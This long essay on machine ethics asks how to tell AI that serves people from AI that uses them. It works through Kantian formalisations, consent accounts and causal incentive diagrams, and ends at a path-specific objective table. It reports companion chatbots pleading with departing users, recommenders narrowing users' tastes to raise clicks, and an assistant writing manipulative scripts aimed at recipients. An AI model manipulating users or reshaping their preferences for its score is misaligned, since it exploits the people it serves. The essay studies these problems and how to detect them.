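# Distinguishing AI that serves human flourishing from AI that uses people as instruments

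## Serving a person and using a person: the terms and four test cases

An AI system can serve the people it deals with, or use them for some other end. Over the past two decades, researchers in machine ethics and value alignment have proposed several tests for telling the two apart. The tests sometimes give different results, even for something as ordinary as a reminder to take a pill.

AI that serves people and AI that uses them are hard to tell apart because they do much the same things. Two imaginary phone apps illustrate the problem. A running coach learns which mornings its user tends to skip, sends her a cheerful message then, and gets her out of the door. A betting app learns which evenings its user tends to stop playing, sends him a free bet then, and keeps him playing. Both apps learn about their users, please them and change what they do, and a log of messages and responses would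 look about the same for each. Most people would still say that the first app helps its user and the second exploits him. To explain why, they would have to look outside the log, to things such as what the two users want from their lives or where the money goes.

To instrumentalise a person is to use them as a tool for some end without giving their own ends or agency due regard. That lack of regard is what makes the use wrong. A passenger does no wrong in using a taxi driver to reach the airport, since the driver agreed to the trip and gets paid. Immanuel Kant called the wrongful kind of use treating someone "merely as a means".

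### Machine ethics and value alignment

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral limits into machines. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, said it concerns how machines behave toward human users, and distinguished it from computer ethics, which traditionally deals with what people do with computers. Some builders write the moral rules in advance, and others have the system learn from examples or experience. Vishwanath and Slavkovik explain in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that builders using the first approach can't write a rule for every situation, while those using the second can't fully control what the system learns.

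Researchers in value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, came to the same question because they worried about control. Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine's decisions, they had better be certain that its purpose matches theirs. Because moral theories conflict, alignment researchers have mostly looked to what people prefer or can agree on instead of picking one theory. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the model for giving the kind they preferred.

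This gives engineers something they can measure. However, Wallach and Vallor (2020) objected in *Moral machines* that utility functions, preferences and system goals have no ethical significance in themselves, and that something may be lost when they replace moral concepts. The objection applies to the difference between serving and using a person. Unlike an approval score, "using someone" is a moral concept, and a system might well raise its score by using someone.

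### The moral vocabulary

Flourishing means a life going well across health, relationships, meaning, character and satisfaction, not only in momentary pleasure. A man who spends every evening on a game he enjoys and loses his friends over it has pleasant evenings but flourishes less. Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons one accepts as one's own. A nurse who turns down a better-paid job to stay near her mother exercises autonomy, even if all her friends think she chose badly.

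Dignity is the worth that every person has equally, and it limits what others may do to a person, however much anyone else would benefit. For example, a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save someone else's life. People have long disagreed about what else dignity requires.

The other three terms name ways of treating people. Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. Compulsory seat belts are a standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds the doctor who withholds information from a patient. *Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001) gives a short definition of exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. A tow-truck driver who finds a family stranded in a blizzard and charges ten times the usual price exploits them, even if they are glad of the tow.

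Manipulation is influence that works around a person's judgment. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes it as neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and philosophers dispute whether it must be hidden or intended. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the guilt trip among everyday tactics. For example, a father might tell his grown daughter to go and enjoy her party, since he is used to sitting alone.

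Paternalism and exploitation differ in whom the act is meant to benefit. Manipulation is a method that can serve either. A carer might manipulate a patient into eating lunch, and a salesman might use the same trick to sell the patient a bed.

### Four test cases

In Case A, a care robot reminds a patient to take a medicine, and the patient refuses. Anderson and Anderson programmed a simple version into Nao, a humanoid robot, and Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how it works. An overseer, typically a physician, enters the time for the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the medicine could do, and how long it would take the patient to lose that good. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each available action would satisfy or violate three duties: to secure the benefit, to prevent the harm and to respect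 the patient's autonomy. It reminds the patient once the calculation favors a reminder over silence. It e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

Case A is hard partly because nobody in it wishes the patient ill or makes money from the dose. The design also assumes a competent adult, so confusion doesn't explain the refusal. The patient may have a good reason to refuse; perhaps the drug leaves her too drowsy to read. The robot couldn't learn that reason from the inputs the article lists, which cover her health but not how she sees her own life.

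Case B is a video recommender that gets more clicks once a user's tastes have narrowed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain why a recommender might push tastes in that direction. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more videos exist for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. In their model, a list of numbers, *u*, records how much the user currently likes each feature of a video, and a second list, *x*, records how much of each feature the video has. The value of watching is their dot product, *u*·*x*. Suppose a user likes cooking and history equally, at 0.5 each. A pure cooking video then scores 0.5. If her tastes move to 1 for cooking and 0 for history, the same video scores 1. Her lost interest in history doesn't lower that score, because the formula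 uses only her tastes at the time she watches.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' tastes toward a single point, and one that optimized only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how far such unwanted shifts happen in practice. Even with good measurements, the case would be hard to judge, because tastes also narrow without a recommender, as when someone takes up chess and stops watching anything else. A user whose tastes have shifted enjoys what she now watches. Her views from a year ago would be a better test of whether the shift was unwanted, but a survey now can't collect them.

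Case C is a companion chatbot that pleads when the user says goodbye. People use companion chatbots for friendship or romance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six of these apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion named Flourish, produced none.

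The researchers then tried some of these replies on 1,161 people who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 98 seconds after a hint that the bot had one more thing to say. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people wrote back to a manipulative farewell, they said again that they wanted to leave.

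Given those numbers, case C is probably the easiest of the four to judge. Still, the users chose a companion that expresses feelings, and De Freitas and others had earlier found that such companions can relieve loneliness. A human friend might also say "leaving already?" and mean it kindly. A test that condemns the chatbot's plea needs a criterion that separates it from the friend's remark, or it must condemn both.

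In case D, a user asks an assistant to write their personal messages in full and is pleased with the result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some users asked what to say to a partner or a date, received a complete script, answered "perfect" and came back for the next one. A few later told the assistant that they regretted sending its words, and one of them said, "It wasn't me."

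Visible regret of this sort is rare. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, roughly one in 5,500. They treat the figure as a lower bound, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. Case D is hard because the usual signs of misuse are missing. The user asked for the message, knew where it came from and liked it, and people have long paid others to write their letters and speeches. If something is wrong here, it is that the message doesn't reflect the person who sends it, and others may notice this before the user does.

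### Who might be doing the using

When a person is used, the one using them may be the AI system, its operator (the company or person that deploys it), or another person acting through it.

The system is at fault if training has produced behaviour that scores well by changing people, whether or not anyone wished to use them. The recommender in case B would fit this description even if nobody at the company had wanted to narrow users' tastes.

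Operators have wishes and money at stake. Commercial recommenders target clicks, purchases and time on the platform because their designers have the platform's interest in mind, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Many companion apps earn from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so a user who stays longer usually brings in more money. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues cannot show whether the pleas in case C come from the operator or from the system. A company may have instructed its chatbot to keep users from leaving, or the underlying model may have picked up clingy goodbyes from human writing and the company saw no reason to remove them. The researchers take the wellness app's clean record as a sign that design intent matters. That seems plausible, but one app can show only that a companion is able to say goodbye without pleading.

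The third candidate is easy to overlook because the person used may not be the one using the AI. Some of the romantic scripts that Sharma and colleagues found came with instructions to wait three or four hours before replying, and with what they call in their summary "psychological manipulation tactics". These targeted the recipient, who had never agreed to deal with an AI. Case A has a milder version of the problem. Whoever enters the figures for harm and benefit decides how insistent the robot will be, so a relative who wanted a compliant patient could enter high figures.

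The remedy depends on whether the system, the operator or the user is responsible. Retraining can fix a fault in the system, but the fix will not last long if the operator profits from the fault. If the user is responsible, an assistant that does everything the user asks makes the problem worse, since it will help the user against the person being used.

### Six tests

The main proposals for telling service from use come down to six tests.

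1. Kant's rule forbids a system to use a person merely as a means, without also treating that person as an end.
2. A causal test looks for an incentive to control the person: a system fails if changing the person's opinions or tastes is a way to score better on its objective, the quantity that its developers set it to maximise.
3. A system is faithful to a person if it does what the person wants, or would endorse after thinking it over.
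4. By the standard of flourishing, what counts is whether the person's life as a whole goes better for having the system in it.
5. Another standard is the person's power to choose, which a good system leaves intact or enlarges.
6. Loyalty requires a system to side with the person it serves when that person's interests conflict with the operator's, much as a lawyer must side with a client.

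## Never merely as a means: Kant's rule written for machines

Immanuel Kant stated what he took to be the supreme principle of morality in several ways. The version about using people, the Formula of Humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity he meant the capacity to act for reasons, including moral ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit opened a lecture on consent with the formula and called it the best-loved statement of Kant's moral law (Parfit 2002).

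For Kant, the ban on using people merely as means was absolute, so no benefit to others could excuse breaking it. It was also only part of morality. Someone who sneers at a stranger isn't using him, but still fails to treat him as an end.

The formula allows many ordinary ways of using people, so it matters what counts as using someone. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, I use you if I intentionally do something to you for some end of mine and intend your presence or participation to help bring it about. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child doesn't use the spectator, who was only in the way, but a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life does use the patient. Some philosophers find the result about the doctor odd. If it is right, the care robot in case A also uses its patient, and the question is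 whether it uses her *merely* as a means.

### When use becomes mere use

Kant's main example is a man who borrows money on a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. The lender, Kant wrote, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot share the end of the action. Some philosophers have based their accounts of using a person merely as a means on whether the person could agree to the treatment, and others on whether the person could share its end.

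On Onora O'Neill's account of possible consent, a person cannot consent to a use if she has no chance to stop it by refusing. Deception takes that chance away because the victim doesn't know what she would be refusing, and a mugger takes it away because he will get the wallet whatever she says. But a collapsed jogger can't refuse resuscitation either, and the passer-by who revives him does nothing wrong. One fix is to blame only a person who has made refusal impossible. However, a man who assaults a victim whom somebody else has drugged would then escape blame, while a husband who lies to his sister-in-law to keep a birthday party secret would not.

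In Christine Korsgaard's account, you use someone merely as a means if he can't share your end, and he can't share it if your behaviour prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. The lender in Kant's false-promise example never got to choose whether to give his money away. But suppose some lost hikers secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask the way. They also hide their end from the person they use, yet it seems harsh to say that they wrong him. On another version, you use someone merely as a means if he couldn't pursue your end without defeating ends of his own that he would refuse to give up. The hikers pass this test, but a tennis player who wants to be the year's champion fails it, because her rival can't share that end while pursuing the title himself.

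Actual agreement is not a reliable test of whether someone is being used merely as a means. An unconscious patient in an emergency room cannot agree to anything, yet a doctor may try an experimental treatment that offers the only hope of saving him. Agreement can also be insufficient. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. Even if she understands and accepts the offer, he still seems to be using her merely as a means.

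Parfit proposed instead that we ask whether the person could rationally consent, that is, whether she would have sufficient reasons to agree if she knew the facts and the choice were hers. In one case, a bystander saves five people on a train track by dropping a man through a trapdoor into the train's path, which kills him. Parfit thought that people have reasons to care about strangers as well as themselves, so the man might have had sufficient reason to agree. On Parfit's account, then, the bystander may not have used him merely as a means. Critics regard this as a serious flaw, and I expect most people who like Kant's rule would agree with them.

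None of these accounts fits every case, but most give the same answer about the pleading chatbot in case C. The user can close the app, so the chatbot doesn't force her to stay. But "I need you" conceals a company's interest in longer sessions, and she can't decide whether to serve an interest she doesn't know about.

"Merely" can also describe an attitude. Parfit considered a rough definition on which we treat someone merely as a means if we use her, ignore her well-being and moral claims, and would do to her whatever best served our aims. He then imagined a gangster who regards a coffee seller this way. The gangster would rob her if it suited him, but today it doesn't, so he pays for his coffee and leaves. By this definition he has treated her merely as a means, yet he has done nothing wrong. So either the definition misses what Kant meant, or treating people merely as means is not always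 wrong.

The gangster example matters for AI because a system might treat its users well only while doing so is to its advantage. Such a system has done nothing wrong so far, and it may have no mind and therefore no attitude to judge. But the coffee seller would still want to know what the gangster will do if robbing her becomes more profitable, and users have the same reason to ask how an app will treat them if its incentives change.

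### Lindner and Bentzen's model

Programmers have rarely tried to implement Kant. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a survey of 60 papers on ethical principles in computing, lists three applied Kantian frameworks and seven utilitarian ones. The most direct attempt at the Formula of Humanity is *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018), which sets consent aside and looks at how an action affects people. In its version of the rule, an action that treats someone as a means must also treat that person as an end.

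To apply it, a modeller first describes the situation in true-or-false variables:

- the actions open to the agent, of which it performs exactly one
- background facts that the agent doesn't control
- the consequences, each with an equation that says what makes it true
- the goals of each action
- the people who count morally, including the agent
- the affect relation, a list of entries such as (*drown*, Alice, −), which records that drowning is bad for Alice.

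In their simplest example, someone presses a light switch so she can read. The equations are *lightOn* := *press* and not *bulbBroken*, and *canReadBook* := *lightOn*. Pressing the switch is a "but-for" cause of being able to read because both are true, and if she had not pressed it, she could not have read.

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for her and none is bad for her. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of treating someone as a means. On the narrow reading (their Reading 1), an action treats her as a means if something in the causal chain leading to a goal affects her, whether well or badly. On the broad reading (their Reading 2), she is treated as a means if the action or any of its but-for consequences affects her, even if the effect does not help achieve the goal. The rule permits an action if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a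 means (for every person *p*, Means(*p*) implies End(*p*)).

Their flowers example shows that the rule can forbid an act that leaves nobody worse off and that a utilitarian would accept. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. The equations are *alice_happy* := *give_flowers* and *celia_happy* := *alice_happy*, and Bob's only goal is *celia_happy*. On the narrow reading, Bob treats Alice as a means because her happiness affects her and is necessary for his goal. On the broad reading, he does so because her happiness is a consequence of his action. His goal does nothing for her, so he does not treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the flowers on both readings. If Bob adds *alice_happy* to his goals, the rule permits him to give her the same flowers.

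The narrow and broad readings give different answers to the trolley problem. A runaway tram will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one. The agent's goals in pulling the lever are that each of the five survives. The narrow reading permits this because the one person is not a means to those goals. If that person somehow survived after the lever was pulled, the five would still be safe, so the death plays no part in saving them. The broad reading forbids pulling the lever because the death would not happen otherwise and is bad for someone whom none of the goals benefits.

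Lindner and Bentzen think the narrow reading is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "using" someone, but they leave the choice to the modeller. They admit the rule is demanding. It requires a taxi passenger to include the driver's earnings among her goals, and a person fighting off a murderer to include keeping the murderer out of jail.

Lindner and Bentzen's rule is also lenient in one respect, because it does not weigh harm done along the way, provided the goals contain something good for the person and nothing bad. If Bob has his leg amputated to save his life, the amputation is bad for him, but its goal, survival, is good for him, so he is an end and the rule permits it. The principle of double effect, an older rule that strictly forbids harm as a means to a good end, would not permit the amputation.

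Both readings of the rule also permit Bob to walk on while Alice drowns, because he isn't using her. Kant thought that we should further other people's ends as far as we can, so Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle" that requires choosing, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob must rescue Alice.

The result about standing by depends on a small modelling choice. Their equation is *drown* := *accident* and not *rescue*. A modeller could just as well describe the same situation as *drown* := *accident* and *refrain*, since Bob either rescues or refrains. Walking on would then be a but-for cause of the drowning, and the broad reading would forbid it without any extra principle.

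### Case C by hand

The pleading chatbot fits this form. The action is *plead*, with *stays* := *plead* and *long_session* := *stays*. The user had wanted to leave, so the affect list contains (*stays*, user, −). The only goal is *long_session*.

When an AI pleads with a user to stay so that the session will last longer, her staying affects her and is necessary for the longer session, so she is a means on both readings. The AI is not treating her as an end, because the longer session does nothing for her. The rule therefore forbids the plea, and most people would agree in this case.

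The modeller now adds another consequence, *comforted* := *stays*, marks it as good for the user and lists it as a second goal. The rule then permits the plea, because one goal benefits her and none harms her. The chatbot still sends the same words, and the user loses just as much sleep. *Stays* still has its minus sign, but this makes no difference because staying now has the same role as Bob's amputated leg.

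The definitions create further problems. Treating someone as an end requires a beneficial goal on the list, but the action need not achieve it, so a plea that comforts nobody would still pass. The verdict also depends on where the modeller puts the minus sign. If it goes beside *long_session* instead of *stays*, one of the goals is bad for the user and the rule forbids the plea, although both variables describe the same quarter of an hour. The meritorious principle doesn't help either. If the list of people includes the app's owner, who gains from long sessions, the principle would favour the plea, because its goals benefit two people, while a plain goodbye meant to let the user get on with her evening has a goal that benefits only one.

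The verdict therefore depends on the declared goals and on a handwritten list of who is affected and how. Lindner and Bentzen built the rule into a software library called HERA, where the modeller supplies both in a short file. They hope such judgments will be used in care robots and robot companions. A company that earns more from longer sessions would then write the file that determines whether its chatbot may plead with users to stay.

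They also meant the models to help people discuss hard cases, and the hand-written entries are useful for that. A critic can point to *comforted* and ask for evidence. In case C the evidence is poor, since enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. But the program can't detect that problem. A stronger test would take the goals from what the developers trained the system to maximise, not from what they say it is for.

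### Kant's other formula

Some researchers have tried to avoid such lists by starting from a different version of Kant's principle, the Formula of Universal Law. It tells people to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim is a personal rule of the form "I will do this for that purpose". In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, Powers (2011) considered the formula a good candidate for machines because it yields rules, which computers can handle.

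Powers considered three ways for a machine to apply it. The machine could deduce actions from facts and check for plain inconsistency. It could use commonsense reasoning, in which rules have exceptions and a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Or it could deliberate as people do when they revise their beliefs to keep them coherent. The consistency check is the easiest to program, but *Deontological Machine Ethics* raises the worry that it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

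Olson (2026) gives a worked-out version in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. The program assumes that everyone with the agent's purpose acts as the agent does and that the agent still acts on the maxim in that world, then checks for a contradiction. For example, Karli plans to get travel money by making a false promise. The program needs some background facts: other people want travel money too, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders stop believing such promises once people break them. In a world where everyone does as Karli does, her promise wouldn't work. She wills both that it works and that it doesn't, so the maxim is impermissible.

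Olson criticises Lindner and Bentzen for resting their rule on an "informal and subjective notion of affect", and the proof about Karli doesn't need such a notion. But someone still has to word the maxim. Olson concedes that the program may permit a murder if we describe it as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

In Case C, the result depends heavily on how the maxim is worded. "I will plead with departing users to lengthen their sessions" may well fail the test, if people would learn to ignore pleas that every companion made. But that assumption may be false, since manipulative farewells were already common in the audited apps and still worked. "I will express affection when we part" probably passes, and an operator would surely prefer that wording.

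### Does the rule need moral insight?

McDonald (2022) argues in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that this difficulty is general. He criticises a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to have neural networks supply the facts and formal logic supply three moral tests: whether everyone could act on the same plan, whether the plan maximises utility, and whether it is consistent with other people's plans. McDonald imagines self-driving cars sold on terms that let the car lock the driver in unless her next errand would do the most good for the most people. These terms pass all three tests, because buyers agree to them, everyone could agree to them, and they maximise utility. But the buyer has let her future self become a mere means to utility.

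McDonald's remedy is to give the Formula of Humanity more weight, but he doubts that a machine could apply it. He argues that telling a person from a thing, or a means from a mere means, takes ethical insight, and he doesn't think descriptive facts alone make the difference obvious. Lindner and Bentzen's model seems to me to support his view. It applies the formula without trouble, but only after a person has used that insight to fill in the affect list.

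His doubt about what machines can recognise is less plausible now that language models can give Kantian reasons for a decision when asked. The harder problem is getting a system to act on Kantian concepts when its training rewards something else.

A different objection is that no machine can be a Kantian agent. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI systems with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. He does what duty requires, but not out of duty, and they argue that a programmed system can't do better because it can't freely choose to act otherwise. They may be right, but their argument is about how much credit a machine deserves. A customer who wants not to be cheated can be satisfied with the shopkeeper, at least as long as honesty is good for business.

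In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) accepts that machines lack Kantian freedom and asks how they should understand the people they serve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI systems should learn human objectives from what people say and do, while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. He favours treating these objectives as preferences over whole future lives. Wright wants machines to treat people instead as Kantian agents, who set their own ends and can act for moral reasons.

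Wright's example is close to case A. A patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows it would be good for her overall. A machine that satisfies preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. Wright's Kantian machine would also assume she wants to be well, but not that she has chosen the treatment. It would respect her refusal, then help her with her fear.

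I find the order of priorities attractive. A defender of Russell could reply that a system that learned her preferences properly would learn how much she minds being overruled. Wright answers that the system would then respect her choice only as one of the things that make her life go better, and so would still treat her power to choose as a means. The two machines might behave alike for years and differ only when the expected gain from overruling her was large enough.

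### Kant in language models

Recent work has applied Kant's ethics to language models through training and prompting instead of logic. The narrowest attempt uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on variants of the game in which the players take turns. The "moral" version of the model has a payoff that gives a weight of 0.5 to a Kantian term based on universalizability, roughly how well a strategy would do if both players followed it. This partly captures Kant's universal law, but the payoff doesn't account for whether one player uses the other as a means.

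In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions, or sets of principles, including a Kantian one that says nobody may treat persons merely as instruments of others' goals. They used each constitution to revise a model's answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on the revised answers. They trained each version on 500 safety examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In some versions, all the safety examples came from a single category, such as harassment.

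The training generalized beyond its examples. Even the Kantian models trained on just one category agreed more with Kantian statements than with other kinds, and agreed with them more than models trained on other constitutions did. But the test statements that Del Pinal and colleagues print are about following moral rules whatever the consequences, so a model could agree with all of them and still plead with a user who wants to log off.

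Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested how precisely one can set a model's moral outlook. They used three open models of about seven to nine billion parameters and scored each answer separately for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When a prompt asked for one framework, that framework's score rose and the other's fell. They then tried steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effect, with scores that differed by at most a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. Sometimes the two vectors produced the same answer word for word. Each vector mostly pushed the model to apply *some* ethical framework.

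A developer who wants Kantian reasons can prompt a model for them, but a vector labelled "Kantian" may produce only general moral talk. Neither method shows that the model will hold to the reasons it gives. Prompting also has the same problem as the hand-written file, because operators write the prompts.

### The four cases

In case A, the reminder passes on nearly every account because the patient can refuse it and its goal is her health. But suppose the robot hides the pill in her yogurt. On O'Neill's account this is wrong, because the patient has no chance to refuse. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits it, because the goal is still her health, the rule doesn't count harm along the way, and the model doesn't include consent. That is a serious gap for a care robot, and it comes from leaving out the part of Kant's example about agreeing.

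The recommender in case B fails if its only goal is clicks. Narrowing the user's tastes affects her and leads to clicks, so she is a means, and the clicks don't benefit her. As with Alice's flowers, showing that the narrowing was good for her wouldn't change the result. The recommender would pass if the operator listed her enjoyment as a goal, which is true enough of most entertainment. Lindner and Bentzen also count only effects that the agent knows about, so a recommender with no representation of its users' tastes would pass too. The consent accounts are stricter here, since a user can't refuse a change that nobody has told her about.

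Case C fails on the consent and shared-end accounts because the plea hides whom it serves. Under the formal rule, whether the case passes depends on the goals the modeller declares.

In case D the assistant does not use its user merely as a means, since she asked for the message and knows where it came from. Whether it uses the recipient merely as a means is less clear. Suppose the goal is to please the user, and she is pleased as soon as she reads the draft. The recipient, who will think the user wrote the message, then resembles the person on the side track. The narrow reading permits the message and the broad reading forbids it. If what pleases the user is the recipient's warm reply, the recipient becomes a means on both readings, and the message is permitted only if its goals include something good for the recipient.

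Kant's formula also covers how people treat themselves. Aylsworth and Castro have argued that students who have ChatGPT write their humanities essays breach a duty to cultivate their own humanity. Martin Sticker's *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026) replies that the ban on treating others as mere means is the better guide to using language models, and applies it to workers whose standing AI may threaten. In *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026), Aylsworth and Castro try to answer objections to their argument, including that it would oblige every student to specialise in the humanities.

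If there is such a duty, it might apply to someone who stops finding her own words for the people she loves. Lindner and Bentzen's rule could not detect such a breach. They tried it on Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents and reported that they had no way to represent what is wrong with that.

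## No incentive to control the person: a causal test

The formal version of Kant's rule relied on goals that a modeller wrote down, so an operator could change the verdict by adding a kind-sounding goal. The causal test depends on what earns the system its reward, not on its declared goals. Under this test, a system uses a person if changing that person is a way for it to get more reward. A betting app that its makers call entertainment still fails if it gets more reward once its users find it harder to stop.

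Here, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the system's score, whether or not the system wants to do it. A chess program has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen because that makes a win more likely, and anyone who knows the rules can work this out without looking inside the program. A researcher can study a recommender the same way, knowing only how it is scored and what its choices affect. The method assumes that the system is good at raising its score.

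### Drawing the incentive

The test grew out of causal influence diagrams, which depict decision problems. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its utility (the score it tries to maximise) and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the square shows what the system can observe before it chooses. People had long used influence diagrams to improve their own decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict what a trained system would do.

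One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. An arrow runs straight from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. A longer route runs from the posts to the user's later opinions and then to the clicks. The recommender might use the longer route by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if it can predict an emotional user's clicks more easily.

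*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) limits a system's incentives for control to things its decision can affect. An earlier definition counted anything the system would change if it had magical powers, so a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. Suppose a lecturer who cares about test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also keeps students away, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision doesn't affect who is ill.

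Everitt and colleagues call the result an instrumental control incentive. To state it, write *Z*(*a*) for the value that some variable, such as the user's tastes, takes after action *a*. Write *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) for the utility that follows. Now keep action *a* but give the variable the value it would have had after a different action, *d*. The utility becomes *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)). The system has an instrumental control incentive over *Z* if, whichever optimal action *a* it takes, there is some *d* for which

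*U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)) ≠ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)).

Where chance plays a part, both sides are expected values, given what the system observes.

This example uses imaginary numbers for the video recommender in case B and assumes, for simplicity, that the user's later clicks depend only on her tastes. She will click 5 times later if her tastes are still varied and 9 times if they have narrowed. A varied feed gets 5 clicks now and keeps her tastes varied, for a total of 10. A narrowing feed gets only 4 clicks now but narrows her tastes, for a total of 13. A recommender that maximises total clicks therefore picks the narrowing feed.

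To test for the incentive, we keep the narrowing feed but give the user the tastes she would have had after the varied feed. The total falls from 13 clicks to 9 (4 + 5). The recommender therefore gains 4 clicks by changing her tastes, so it has an incentive to control them.

Often nobody knows such numbers, but the diagram alone can rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that some choice of numbers would create an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Even with such a path, other numbers would create no incentive. If the user in case B clicked 5 times later whatever her tastes, the path could stay in the diagram but the incentive would be gone.

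An auditor could use this criterion before anyone has measured how strongly feeds affect tastes. However, the auditor needs a causal diagram with the right arrows, and can't use the criterion to compare the strength of two incentives. It would flag both a recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing its users and a betting app that depends on changing them.

One objection is that if every incentive to change a person counted as using them, teaching would count too. A language tutor scored on its pupils' test results has an instrumental control incentive over what they know, and that is what the pupils want from it. The test therefore needs to specify which parts of a person a system should not try to change for the sake of its score.

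### Holding tastes at their default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call these parts "delicate state". A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example. A developer could try to reward a recommender for giving its users the right beliefs, but someone would have to decide which beliefs were right, and writing down such a ranking may be unethical. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the system's reason to influence those beliefs in either direction.

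Everitt and colleagues had suggested a simple way to do this. Instead of rewarding the recommender for real clicks, developers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user as she originally was. Changing her opinions would then not increase its reward, but the recommender would still try to find posts she likes. The predictions must be about the original user, because a model that learned from clicks influenced by earlier posts would reward the recommender for that influence.

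A path-specific objective generalises this idea. Developers choose a default action, *ā*, and score every other action as if the delicate state were what the default would have produced. They replace the ordinary score, *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), with *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)). This cuts the path through the delicate state and leaves the other paths intact.

Developers can set the default in several ways. They can simulate how tastes would develop under a policy they trust, such as a random feed. They can write a rule for how tastes usually drift. Or they can freeze tastes as they are now, which is roughly what Everitt and colleagues had proposed.

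Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns the 10. A path-specific agent scores its options as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

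If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues often want this, because the agent can respond to changes it had no reason to cause. But its score gives it no reason to pull the person out, much as Lindner and Bentzen's rule let Bob walk past Alice while she drowned.

In case B, the varied feed is the default. The last row of the table shows a narrowing feed that is also more enjoyable from the start.

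| Feed | Clicks now | Clicks later | Ordinary score | Later clicks with default tastes | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Narrowing | 4 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Narrowing, more enjoyable now | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 |

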